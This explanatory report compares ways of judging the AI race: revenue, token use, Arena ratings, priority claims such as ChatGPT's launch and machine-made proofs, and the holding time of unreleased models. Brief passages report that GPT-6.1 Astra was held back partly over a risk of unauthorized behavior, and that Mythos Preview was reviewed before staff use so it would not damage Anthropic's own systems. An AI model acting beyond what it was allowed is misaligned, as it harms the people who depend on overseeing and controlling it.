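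The correction made the comparison less fair because it counted only OpenAI's own share of some partner sales but the full value of Anthropic's. A fair comparison needs one method for both companies and, ideally, one date. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown by 47 percent between the second and third quarters. If its run rate also grew at that pace during October, it stood at about $71 billion at the end of September, compared with OpenAI's $70 billion when both count partners' sales in full. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that counting only its own share would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. That would put Anthropic at $64 billion to $67 billion, compared with $50 billion for OpenAI. These rough estimates suggest that the companies were about level when partners' sales were counted in full, and that Anthropic was clearly ahead when only each company's own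 share was counted.

Revenue can also understate growth in use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so use of its models must have grown faster than its sales. The gap between use and revenue is probably much larger for Chinese developers. The country's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some of their revenue comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, where it is hard to tell how much of a sale is due to the model.

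### Tokens, downloads and countries

The Chinese firms look much stronger when usage is measured in tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 85 trillion tokens in a month on the marketplace OpenRouter. Those tokens would have cost at least $680 million at Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens. Most of the buyers presumably would not have paid Anthropic that much, so DeepSeek's lead in tokens doesn't mean it took an equal amount of business from anyone.

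Tokens are also an uneven measure of work. A model that reasons at length uses more tokens to reach the same answer, and an agent that fails and tries again uses more still. Developers on a marketplace can switch models by changing a line in their settings, so they probably respond to a price cut sooner than a company with a yearly contract.

Downloads, the obvious measure for open-weight models, are a poor guide to the number of users. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated testing system may download the same files every night without serving anyone. Download counts also favor small models, which run on a laptop, because few people own machines that could run a model as large as Kimi K3. Download charts for phone apps have a different weakness. Sina points out that a new feature or a round of advertising can push an app up the chart.

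Adoption by country can mean how much a country's people use AI or whose AI they use. Ukraine does well by the first measure without a leading model of its own. When American companies adopt Chinese models, they increase both American adoption and China's product lead.

### Blind votes on Arena

The measures above all mix people's opinion of a model with its price and brand. Arena, a public website, removes most of the influence of price and brand. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena measures something between capability and product success, because voters compare answers without paying for them or having to fit them into their work.

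Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. The probability that model A wins a vote against model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A computer searches for the set of ratings under which the recorded votes would have been most likely. Two models don't need to have met, as long as both have faced some of the same opponents. CAISI's capability scale uses the same curve, except that its odds are those of solving a task and Arena's are those of pleasing a voter.

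Stanford HAI used these ratings to compare countries. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point difference by 1,464 and reported an American lead of 2.7 percent.

That percentage has no meaning, because Arena's scale, like Epoch AI's, has no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, its predictions would stay the same, but the American lead would be 1.6 percent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4 percent.

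The 39-point gap corresponds to odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, in the leader's favor. That is 56 percent of the votes if a tie counts as half a win. Other gaps in the Index can be converted the same way.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Reported as | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed v. open models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed v. open models, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
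| US v. Chinese models, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Closed v. open models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| US v. Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

On Arena, 56 percent is nearly an even split. The Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", which was more or less true for everyday questions. But visitors choose their own questions, and strong models can answer many of them well, so the votes may hardly show a big difference on the hardest tasks, as happens with a benchmark that has become too easy. The Arena result is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have run seven months behind on average. Voters may also reward length or formatting, though the Index used the version of the ratings that adjusts for style.

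### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately before release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Stanford HAI's summary of the study notes that developers introduce a selection effect when they can test or swap variants out of public view. Some developers also received far more of Arena's data than others, and training on more of this data improved results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect adaptation to the site.

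Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and chance in the votes gives each rating a typical error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. This selection effect is half the size of the American lead over China in March 2026.

Arena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, so it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models would make no sense, since nobody else could try them.

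The second answer is reasonable, though Arena could still publish how many variants each developer tested. The first is weaker, because a small laboratory may not be able to afford dozens of variants. Luck matters less, though, once the released model collects new votes. Any remaining lead reflects a real advantage in pleasing Arena's voters, which may or may not carry over to anything else. Critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of Llama 4 for the leaderboard, which Meta disputed.

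### Whether competition makes models alike

If every developer tries to please the same voters, their models might become interchangeable, and a product lead would then depend on price and marketing. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, first with a mathematical model and then with data from Arena and OpenRouter.

In the model, each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics. A production function describes how much skill the developer gets for its money. The developer's payoff is its average chance of winning a comparison against each rival, weighted by how much the leaderboard values each skill, minus the cost of the investment. The developers are in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only its own investment.

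Developers with the same production function can settle on the same mix of skills, but differences between developers can keep their mixes different. In one example, two skills are valued equally, and each developer gets four times as much as its rival from investing in its own specialty. In one equilibrium, each invests only in that specialty. But a shared leaderboard can outweigh such differences. In another example, two developers with very different production functions end up with almost identical profiles, because both invest in whatever best raises the skill that carries more weight.

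Raman and colleagues also give conditions under which followers catch up. If each additional dollar buys less improvement than the one before, the leader slows down while followers can still improve more cheaply. The gaps then shrink, provided that followers invest where they are behind.

The Arena data covered 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 onward, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not shrink only because the same companies released more models. Developers also improved more in categories where they were further behind. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next releases gained about 4.8 points more.

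Even so, the models kept different strengths. The study compared developers across eight categories, adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. Google and Meta were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Chance alone would almost never produce that over eleven quarters, though the quarters are not fully independent, because a developer's best model can stay the same for several of them. These differences shrank later in the period.

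Usage on OpenRouter became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026. The study measured this with the "effective number" of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared market shares. Four developers with 25 percent each have an effective number of 4, but if one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, it is about 1.9. Over the period, the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold and that of models grew 2.4-fold.

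Quality still mattered to these users, but only somewhat. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70 percent of the tokens that the study could match to an Arena rating. A model 150 points behind would lose about 70 percent of its votes against the leader, so that range includes some clearly weaker models. OpenRouter also sends some traffic to models automatically, so not every token reflects a person's choice. The study doesn't establish that leaderboards caused any of these trends. The top models' Arena ratings may be close partly because voters can no longer tell good answers apart.

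### What moves usage besides the model

In March 2026, OpenAI ranked fourth among AI developers on Arena, judged by each company's best model, behind Anthropic, xAI and Google. Yet ChatGPT remained the most-used assistant in the world. The ratings were close enough that Anthropic's model would have won only about 53 percent of votes against OpenAI's. But the quality of answers alone does not easily explain why Claude's phone app had a twelfth as many users as ChatGPT's. Habit and a famous name presumably explain much of the gap.

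A company can also gain users by putting its assistant where they already are. Google can build Gemini into its search engine and Android phones, and Microsoft can add Copilot to office software that companies have already bought. Many of those people start using an assistant without comparing it with others. Hale found consumers increasingly turning to Gemini in June, and in late October Google's best model was still well behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Placement may explain the shift, or Gemini may have been good enough for what most people wanted, but usage figures can't show which.

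Price causes the same problem whenever a developer changes it along with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than its predecessor, so its usage could rise even among customers who noticed no difference in the answers.

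## The view that whoever was first leads, and why "first to market" is ambiguous

Some people prefer to judge the race by who did something first, because a launch date is fixed while usage changes with every price cut. They also argue that two developers who reach the same result a year apart may have shown quite different ability. The first had no finished example to copy and couldn't be sure the result was possible. The second knew it was, and could try the product, read whatever the pioneer published, hire some of its staff or distill its model.

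OpenAI's recent work in mathematics suggests how valuable that knowledge can be. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth motion under these equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, and it had a proof for Navier–Stokes on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The rumor was partly wrong. OpenAI later traced it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem, not Navier–Stokes itself. The rumor was not the only cause of OpenAI's result, since the company also had a much stronger model than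 before, but it seems to have determined when the company tried.

Dates are also easier to check than test scores. To verify a benchmark result, an evaluator has to rerun the test with the same harness and settings, while one report from the day is usually enough to verify a launch. Later reports can get the date wrong. Heaven (2023), in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*, wrote ten weeks after OpenAI launched its chatbot that the company had released it in December. Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*, a post created on November 30, 2022, shows that the launch was on that date, because it describes it as that day's news. A page may also have been written later than its date. Willison's (2023) blog entry on the release of Anthropic's Claude is dated March 14, 2023, but includes a note that he added it in February 2026.

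A date can prove that something existed by a certain day, but proving that it was first requires the dates of every rival, including any that were not announced.

Some people doubt that a race without a finish line can have a winner. Ng (2025), in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, contrasts AI with the Olympic 100-meter dash, where a tiny advantage in speed separates gold from silver. He thinks an advantage in AI brings a proportionate gain in growth and national power. If he is right, a developer that is first by two months gains about two months, unless an early start has lasting effects on the market.

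### Five questions inside one phrase

Almost anyone can be first in a narrow enough category. DeepSeek's R1, which earned credit as an early reasoning model, came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and two months after Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. R1 was the first model with downloadable weights to roughly match the full version of OpenAI's o1, which is a real achievement but in a narrower category. In a very broad category, it can be hard to tell whether anyone is first. "Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed test, so Ng expects that any company declaring it will have reached a marketing milestone more than a technical one.

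Anyone who claims to have been first also has to say at which stage. A system can go through several: a paper, internal use, a demonstration, access through a waiting list, commercial sale, and availability to everyone. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, let selected developers use the model from June, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. If a rival had opened a similar model to everyone in early 2021, both companies could have claimed to be first to market.

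Who was first to market also depends on which market is meant. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, where Baidu opened Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to the public that August. Developers and consumers are also different markets, and programmers may have known about a model for some time before the public hears of it.

"First to market" also leaves open how good a product must be to count. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords from what a person typed and turned them into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Without a minimum standard of quality, ELIZA would count as the winner of the chatbot race, but whoever sets the standard can choose one that suits the competitor they favor.

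Finally, the maker of a model, the maker of a product that uses it and the inventors of the underlying method can each have a fair claim to being first. Microsoft opened a new chat mode in Bing to a waiting list in February 2023. Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name, Microsoft revealed that the chat mode ran on GPT-4. Microsoft was therefore first to market with OpenAI's model. GPT-4 was in turn built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

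A single achievement can have up to 18 different firsts, one for each combination of six stages and three kinds of maker, even without distinguishing between markets or levels of quality. The table lists six firsts from the history of chatbots, comparing only LaMDA, BlenderBot 3, Galactica, Character.AI, Claude and ChatGPT, and their developers.

| First to… | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the network design that all six use | Google | June 2017 |
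| Announce its system | Google (LaMDA) | May 2021 |
| Publish a method for training a large dialogue model by reinforcement learning from human feedback | Anthropic | April 2022 |
| Open its system to the public of a whole country | Meta (BlenderBot 3) | August 2022 |
| Open a chatbot as a start-up's main product | Character.AI | September 2022 |
| Reach 100 million users | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | January 2023 |

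### The chatbots before ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA at its developer conference on May 18, 2021, showing sample conversations in which the model played Pluto and a paper airplane. Outsiders could not use it. A technical paper followed in January 2022. On August 25, 2022, Google began taking sign-ups for AI Test Kitchen, an app that let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in three narrow demonstrations, including one limited to conversations about dogs.

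Meta was less cautious and put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and could search the web. Within days, journalists were quoting its rude remarks about Meta's chief executive.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who helped build LaMDA, left Google and founded Character.AI. They opened a test version to the public on September 16, 2022, six weeks after BlenderBot 3. Its users talk with invented or famous characters, and many use it more for entertainment than for help with work.

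Meta tried again on November 15 with Galactica, a model for scientists trained on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other texts. Scientists quickly showed that Galactica wrote confident nonsense and made up references, and Meta took down the public demo on November 17, thirteen days before ChatGPT appeared. Galactica mostly wrote summaries and articles and did not hold conversations, so it belongs in this history only if the category is language models the public could try.

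Anthropic's Claude is the hardest case to assign a date to. Anthropic released it on March 14, 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, as a web chat and through a programming interface. But in February 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei said on a podcast that the company had an early version before ChatGPT came out and held it back. According to NDTV, Amodei worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision "very commercially expensive."

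A chief executive who says this three years later is describing his company as both capable and responsible, so the claim needs support from someone else or from an earlier date. Two accounts from 2023 give it some support. Thompson (2023), in *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next*, listed a first internal version of Claude that finished training in August 2022. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The months differ, perhaps because a model goes through several rounds of training, but both are before ChatGPT's release, and both accounts are much older than the podcast. Neither shows how good that early version was or how much work it still needed before public release.

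If a working internal system is enough to be first, Google has a better claim than Anthropic, because it was already demonstrating LaMDA in May 2021. OpenAI also held back GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released on March 14, 2023, the same day as Claude.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two weeks after deciding to do so. The Verge (2024) reports that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made the final decision in mid-November to launch on the last day of the month, and that the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans. Much of the system already existed, and a small group of outsiders had been testing it. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, recalled that about 10 percent of them used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw this use as an early sign that the product might last.

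### What ChatGPT was first at

ChatGPT was not the first chatbot, the first built on a large language model, or the first of those open to the public. OpenAI (2022) wrote in the launch announcement that ChatGPT came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Developers had already been paying to use models from that series for months. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that people inside OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology and expected little of it.

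ChatGPT has a good claim to be the first general-purpose assistant, trained on dialogue with human feedback, that people in many countries could use free and without a waiting list. Each part of that description excludes at least one other company. Anthropic had such an assistant but had not released it to the public, Google had a waiting list, Meta admitted only Americans and had not used the same kind of training, and Character.AI mainly offered characters rather than an assistant.

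To train the chatbot, OpenAI first had people write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. It rewrote the data from InstructGPT, an earlier model for following instructions, as dialogue, mixed it with the new conversations, and trained the model to imitate the result. Next, trainers ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a reply. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the chatbot so its replies earned higher predicted ratings. OpenAI repeated the process several times. It says the methods were the same as InstructGPT's, with small differences in how it collected the data.

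People took up ChatGPT far faster than OpenAI's earlier models. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that GPT-3 took up to two years to gain a million users, while ChatGPT took five days. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users by January 2023. But GPT-3 was a tool for programmers and had a waiting list for much of those two years, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model people would have preferred.

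OpenAI had changed the interface, the price and the training at the same time, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects. Earlier releases allow rough comparisons. On November 28, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave developers a new GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, that it had also trained with human feedback. Anyone with an account could use it in the Playground, a web page with a panel of technical settings where the user typed some text and the model continued it. OpenAI charged by the token once a trial credit ran out. The model was closely related to ChatGPT's but didn't attract a mass audience, which suggests that the chat window and free access made a large difference.

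They can't have been enough by themselves, because BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI had both and neither grew nearly as fast. The comparison is imperfect, since Meta limited BlenderBot 3 geographically and Character.AI focused on entertainment. Still, the obvious remaining difference is the quality of the answers, which depends on the training and the underlying model. OpenAI's launch announcement included an example in which a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if this had happened and described how excited he was, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example itself, and it warned in the same announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

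Free, immediate access probably explains most of the rapid early growth, since a company cannot gain a million users in five days through a waiting list. The chat window let people who had never written a prompt use the model, and the training made the answers good enough that many of them came back. OpenAI deserves credit for combining all three first. It is harder to credit the company with foresight, since by Heaven's account nobody there was prepared for a hit.

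### Two products called Deep Research

Google used the name Deep Research first. On December 11, 2024, it gave subscribers to its $20-a-month Gemini plan an agent by that name that draws up a research plan, searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with links to its sources. OpenAI launched an agent for the same job, also called deep research, 53 days later, on February 2, 2025, at first only on its $200-a-month plan.

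Google's agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, while OpenAI's used a version of its o3 reasoning model that the company had trained on browsing and research tasks. OpenAI reported that its agent scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, compared with 9.1 percent for its older o1 model. OpenAI gave no score for Google's agent, so the figures don't show how much better OpenAI's was. Google moved its own agent to a reasoning model in March 2025, which suggests that it thought the change worthwhile.

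Google was first to sell a research agent under the name "Deep Research", and OpenAI was the first of the two to build one on a reasoning model. The idea was older than either product. OpenAI had published WebGPT, a model that searched the web and cited what it found, in December 2021, and an open-source tool called GPT Researcher had been available since 2023. Perplexity, a search start-up, released a third "Deep Research" on February 14, 2025, and let people use it a few times a day for free, which neither Google nor OpenAI did at the time.

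### Gold-level scores at the 2025 Olympiad

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the 2025 problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. On July 21, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think.

OpenAI had asked three former medalists to grade its proofs, and it published the proofs so that others could check them. Google DeepMind's proofs went to the contest's own coordinators, who graded them by the official marking scheme. This difference mattered more than usual because the threshold for a gold medal that year was 35 points, and losing a single point for a gap in an argument would have turned gold into silver.

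OpenAI was first to announce a gold-level score, and Google DeepMind was first of the two to have one that the organizers had graded. The two-day gap is not evidence of whose model was better, or even whose finished first. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's head, said the company had waited because the organizers had asked AI developers to let the students be recognized first. OpenAI said it had published after the closing ceremony, as one organizer had requested.

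A third company, Harmonic, waited until July 28 to announce that its system had also solved five problems. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so Harmonic had a claim to the first gold-level result with formal proofs. Google released a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan on August 1, but that version reached only bronze level in Google's own tests.

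### Credit for proofs by machine

Mathematicians have argued about priority for centuries, usually over who proved what and whose ideas they used. OpenAI's 2026 results raised both questions. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians were already objecting to the company's approach in August, when it released ten AI-generated results.

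In October OpenAI announced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. One of the Millennium problems is to prove that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists, but the mass gap remained open.

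OpenAI's model produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on September 9, and formal verification was complete on October 16, according to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026). OpenAI announced the proof on October 26 but did not release it, because the outside experts it had recruited advised holding the material back. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called such manuscripts "raw research data" and described the experts as shepherds who would help others understand them. The experts put the formal proof online on November 10, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026). Most mathematicians therefore could not read a proof until 62 days after the model wrote one. If someone else had published a complete proof on November 1, both sides could reasonably have claimed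 to be first.

The five experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, gave their verdict in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They explain that a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether it proves the theorem that the company announced. The theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

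That last finding doesn't affect OpenAI's priority for the proof, because a missing citation doesn't make a theorem less true. But it weakens the argument that being first shows a model can succeed without examples to follow. The model had examples in earlier researchers' work, and readers can't judge how much it added until someone sets out what those researchers had already done. Douglas and colleagues think a short delay before publication is useful for this reason, though they have stopped imposing one until physicists have discussed the policy.

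The September dispute over Navier–Stokes depended more on exactly which problem each team had solved. Alpöge and Buckmaster had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents had shown that the Euler equations can break down without such a force, and that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with one. These are three different results, and OpenAI recognized the other team's priority on the Euler equations with a force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originated the approach of building breakdowns with an outside force and had worked on it for several years.

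Even the Navier–Stokes prize problem can be read in two ways. The official wording allows an outside force, so OpenAI's proof resolves the problem as written. Scientific American notes that many experts imagine the problem without the force, and that it isn't clear whether anyone can extend the proof to that case. It could therefore be fair to say both that OpenAI was first to solve Navier–Stokes and that nobody has solved the version most people care about.

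There was also a dispute about whether OpenAI had been guided by the work of Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had used its coding tool, Codex, in that work. Buckmaster said an OpenAI researcher told him the model had no access to his prompts but would not say whether its training had involved user data. OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use the leading laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries.

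The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. A company's name on a paper doesn't show how much the mathematicians and the models each did.

### What a claim of priority has to state

To make a claim that others can check, a claimant has to answer all five questions. They should define the achievement narrowly enough to test, give the stage and its date, and name the market if there is one. They should also state the quality standard, who confirmed that the system met it, and which people or models did each part of the work. Since nobody can search every laboratory, an honest claimant will usually say "the first known".

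For ChatGPT, such a claim might read: "On November 30, 2022, OpenAI became the first developer known to offer the public, in many countries and free of charge, a general-purpose assistant trained on dialogue with human feedback." For the Olympiad, it might read: "On July 21, 2025, Google DeepMind announced a score of 35 out of 42 from an AI model, graded by the contest's coordinators." A rival can refute the first claim by pointing to an earlier assistant that fits the description, and anyone can check the second with the organizers.

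OpenAI has come close to this standard before. In February 2026 it tried First Proof, a set of research problems whose authors had already found solutions. It gave the time, to the minute, when it shared its attempts, and listed the five it thought were probably right. After experts commented, it withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) separated the contributions to a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, so readers can decide which deserves the most credit. GPT-5.2 proposed the formula, an internal model proved it, and the human authors verified it.

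Even a perfectly stated claim to have been first is imperfect evidence of who leads, because an early release may show only that a developer was willing to release. Google had much more to lose than OpenAI in 2022. CNBC reported at the time that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told employees that December that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Anthropic gives a different reason for holding Claude back, but the effect on the order of release was the same. Meta released early twice and got little credit for it.

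ChatGPT gave Google a strong reason to hurry, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened on March 21, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT, with a waiting list and only in the United States and Britain. It ran on a small version of LaMDA, which Google replaced with a newer model in May. If caution had been the only thing holding Google back, it could presumably have released a better chatbot sooner.

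Anthropic's fifteen-week delay is harder to interpret, because the company may have spent it improving Claude, and outsiders can't compare the 2022 version with the one it released. Release order alone can't show which company had the better model in November 2022, and the same is true of the models that developers held back in 2026. OpenAI did show that it could keep a chatbot running for a million users in its first week, which a private demonstration doesn't require.

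## The view that the real lead lies in unreleased models and resources

A developer can have a strong model for months before any outsider tests it. People who take this view would therefore rank developers by the best model each one has, released or not, and by the resources it has to build the next one. They think public models are a poor guide to either, because release dates often depend on things other than how capable a model is.

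Safety reviews are the most visible cause of delay. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Part of the reason was that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

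Legal restrictions can also keep a model off the market, as when the US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A developer may prefer to sell a smaller, distilled model if the original is expensive to run. It may also delay a release to stop rivals from distilling the model. scaling01 points out that even using a stronger model to judge a weaker one's answers can count as distillation, and that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories.

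If every developer waited three months before releasing a model, public rankings would be three months out of date but still in the right order. The order can be wrong when some developers wait longer than others.

### Correcting for holding time

A developer's holding time is the time between having a model ready and releasing it. When two developers reach the same level of capability, the gap between them is

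true gap = public gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

In an invented example, the leader finishes a model on January 1 and releases it on April 1. The follower finishes an equally good model on August 1 and releases it on September 1. Going by release dates, the follower is 5 months behind. But the leader held its model for 3 months and the follower for 1, so the true gap is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 months, the time from January 1 to August 1. If the follower had instead finished its model on March 1 and held it for 6 months, the true gap would be 2 months.

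Release dates misstate the gap between two developers only if one keeps its models secret for longer than the other. If both wait a year before release, the gap between their release dates is the real gap.

A change in holding time can look like a change in the size of the lead. Suppose the leader in the example starts holding models for 5 months instead of 3, and nothing else changes. The public gap shrinks from 5 months to 3, and observers may well conclude that the follower is catching up. This is essentially how scaling01 explained the apparent catch-up of Moonshot's Kimi K3. He also suggests that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap, which would raise his estimate from about five months, based on public models, to about six. That extra month is a guess, because outsiders don't know when Chinese developers' models were ready.

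Both holding times must also start at the same stage. "Ready" could mean the end of training, the first use by staff or the end of a safety review. OpenAI now has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An analyst who counted from the end of training for one company and from internal deployment for another would miscalculate the gap between them.

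### The dates of Claude Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows unusually clearly how long a company kept a model internal before announcing it. Anthropic writes that early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure it would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The first early version became available to staff on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7.

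Even then, only a small number of partners could use Mythos Preview, and only for defending against hackers. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, which would help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic could have released it generally, because the company's safety policy did not require withholding it.

Anthropic held its model for six weeks before releasing it. If a follower held an equally capable model for two weeks, the true gap would be four weeks longer than the gap between their public releases. If the follower also held its model for six weeks, the two gaps would be the same.

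The six-week figure is uncertain because staff received an early version in February. The final version was probably ready later, in which case Anthropic held it for less than six weeks before announcing it. The general public never got it.

A model can also remain partly hidden after its release. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Testing Fable 5 can therefore understate what the same model does for those partners.

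scaling01 knew about the February date but used April 7 in his estimates, because he didn't know when other developers' models had reached their staff. This was a sensible choice. Correcting only Anthropic's date would have lengthened the American lead by six weeks just because Anthropic had published it.

### What an unreleased model's work reveals

Outsiders can also judge a hidden model by its results. OpenAI's September proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and quantum Yang–Mills theory, for example, came from an internal model. A proof like this sets a minimum for what the developer's system could do at the time, and experts or a computer can check it without access to the model.

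Announced results from unreleased models are of limited use for ranking developers, because companies choose which successes to announce and outsiders rarely hear about failed attempts. If a rival announces nothing, it may lack a comparable model, or it may not have tried the same problem.

A remarkable result may also owe as much to a large computing budget as to a better model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more computing power with their models than the public does. The figure is loose, but that much extra computing power would let companies do much more even with the same model.

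An unreleased model's most important use may be helping to build the next one. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much code each person at the company contributes, and it marks the date staff got Mythos Preview separately from the release date. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers were producing about eight times as many lines of code a day as they once had. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Whatever the true gain, it began when staff got the model, so a ranking that starts from the release date misses the weeks between the two dates.

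### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about progress inside a developer comes from the evaluator METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

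METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

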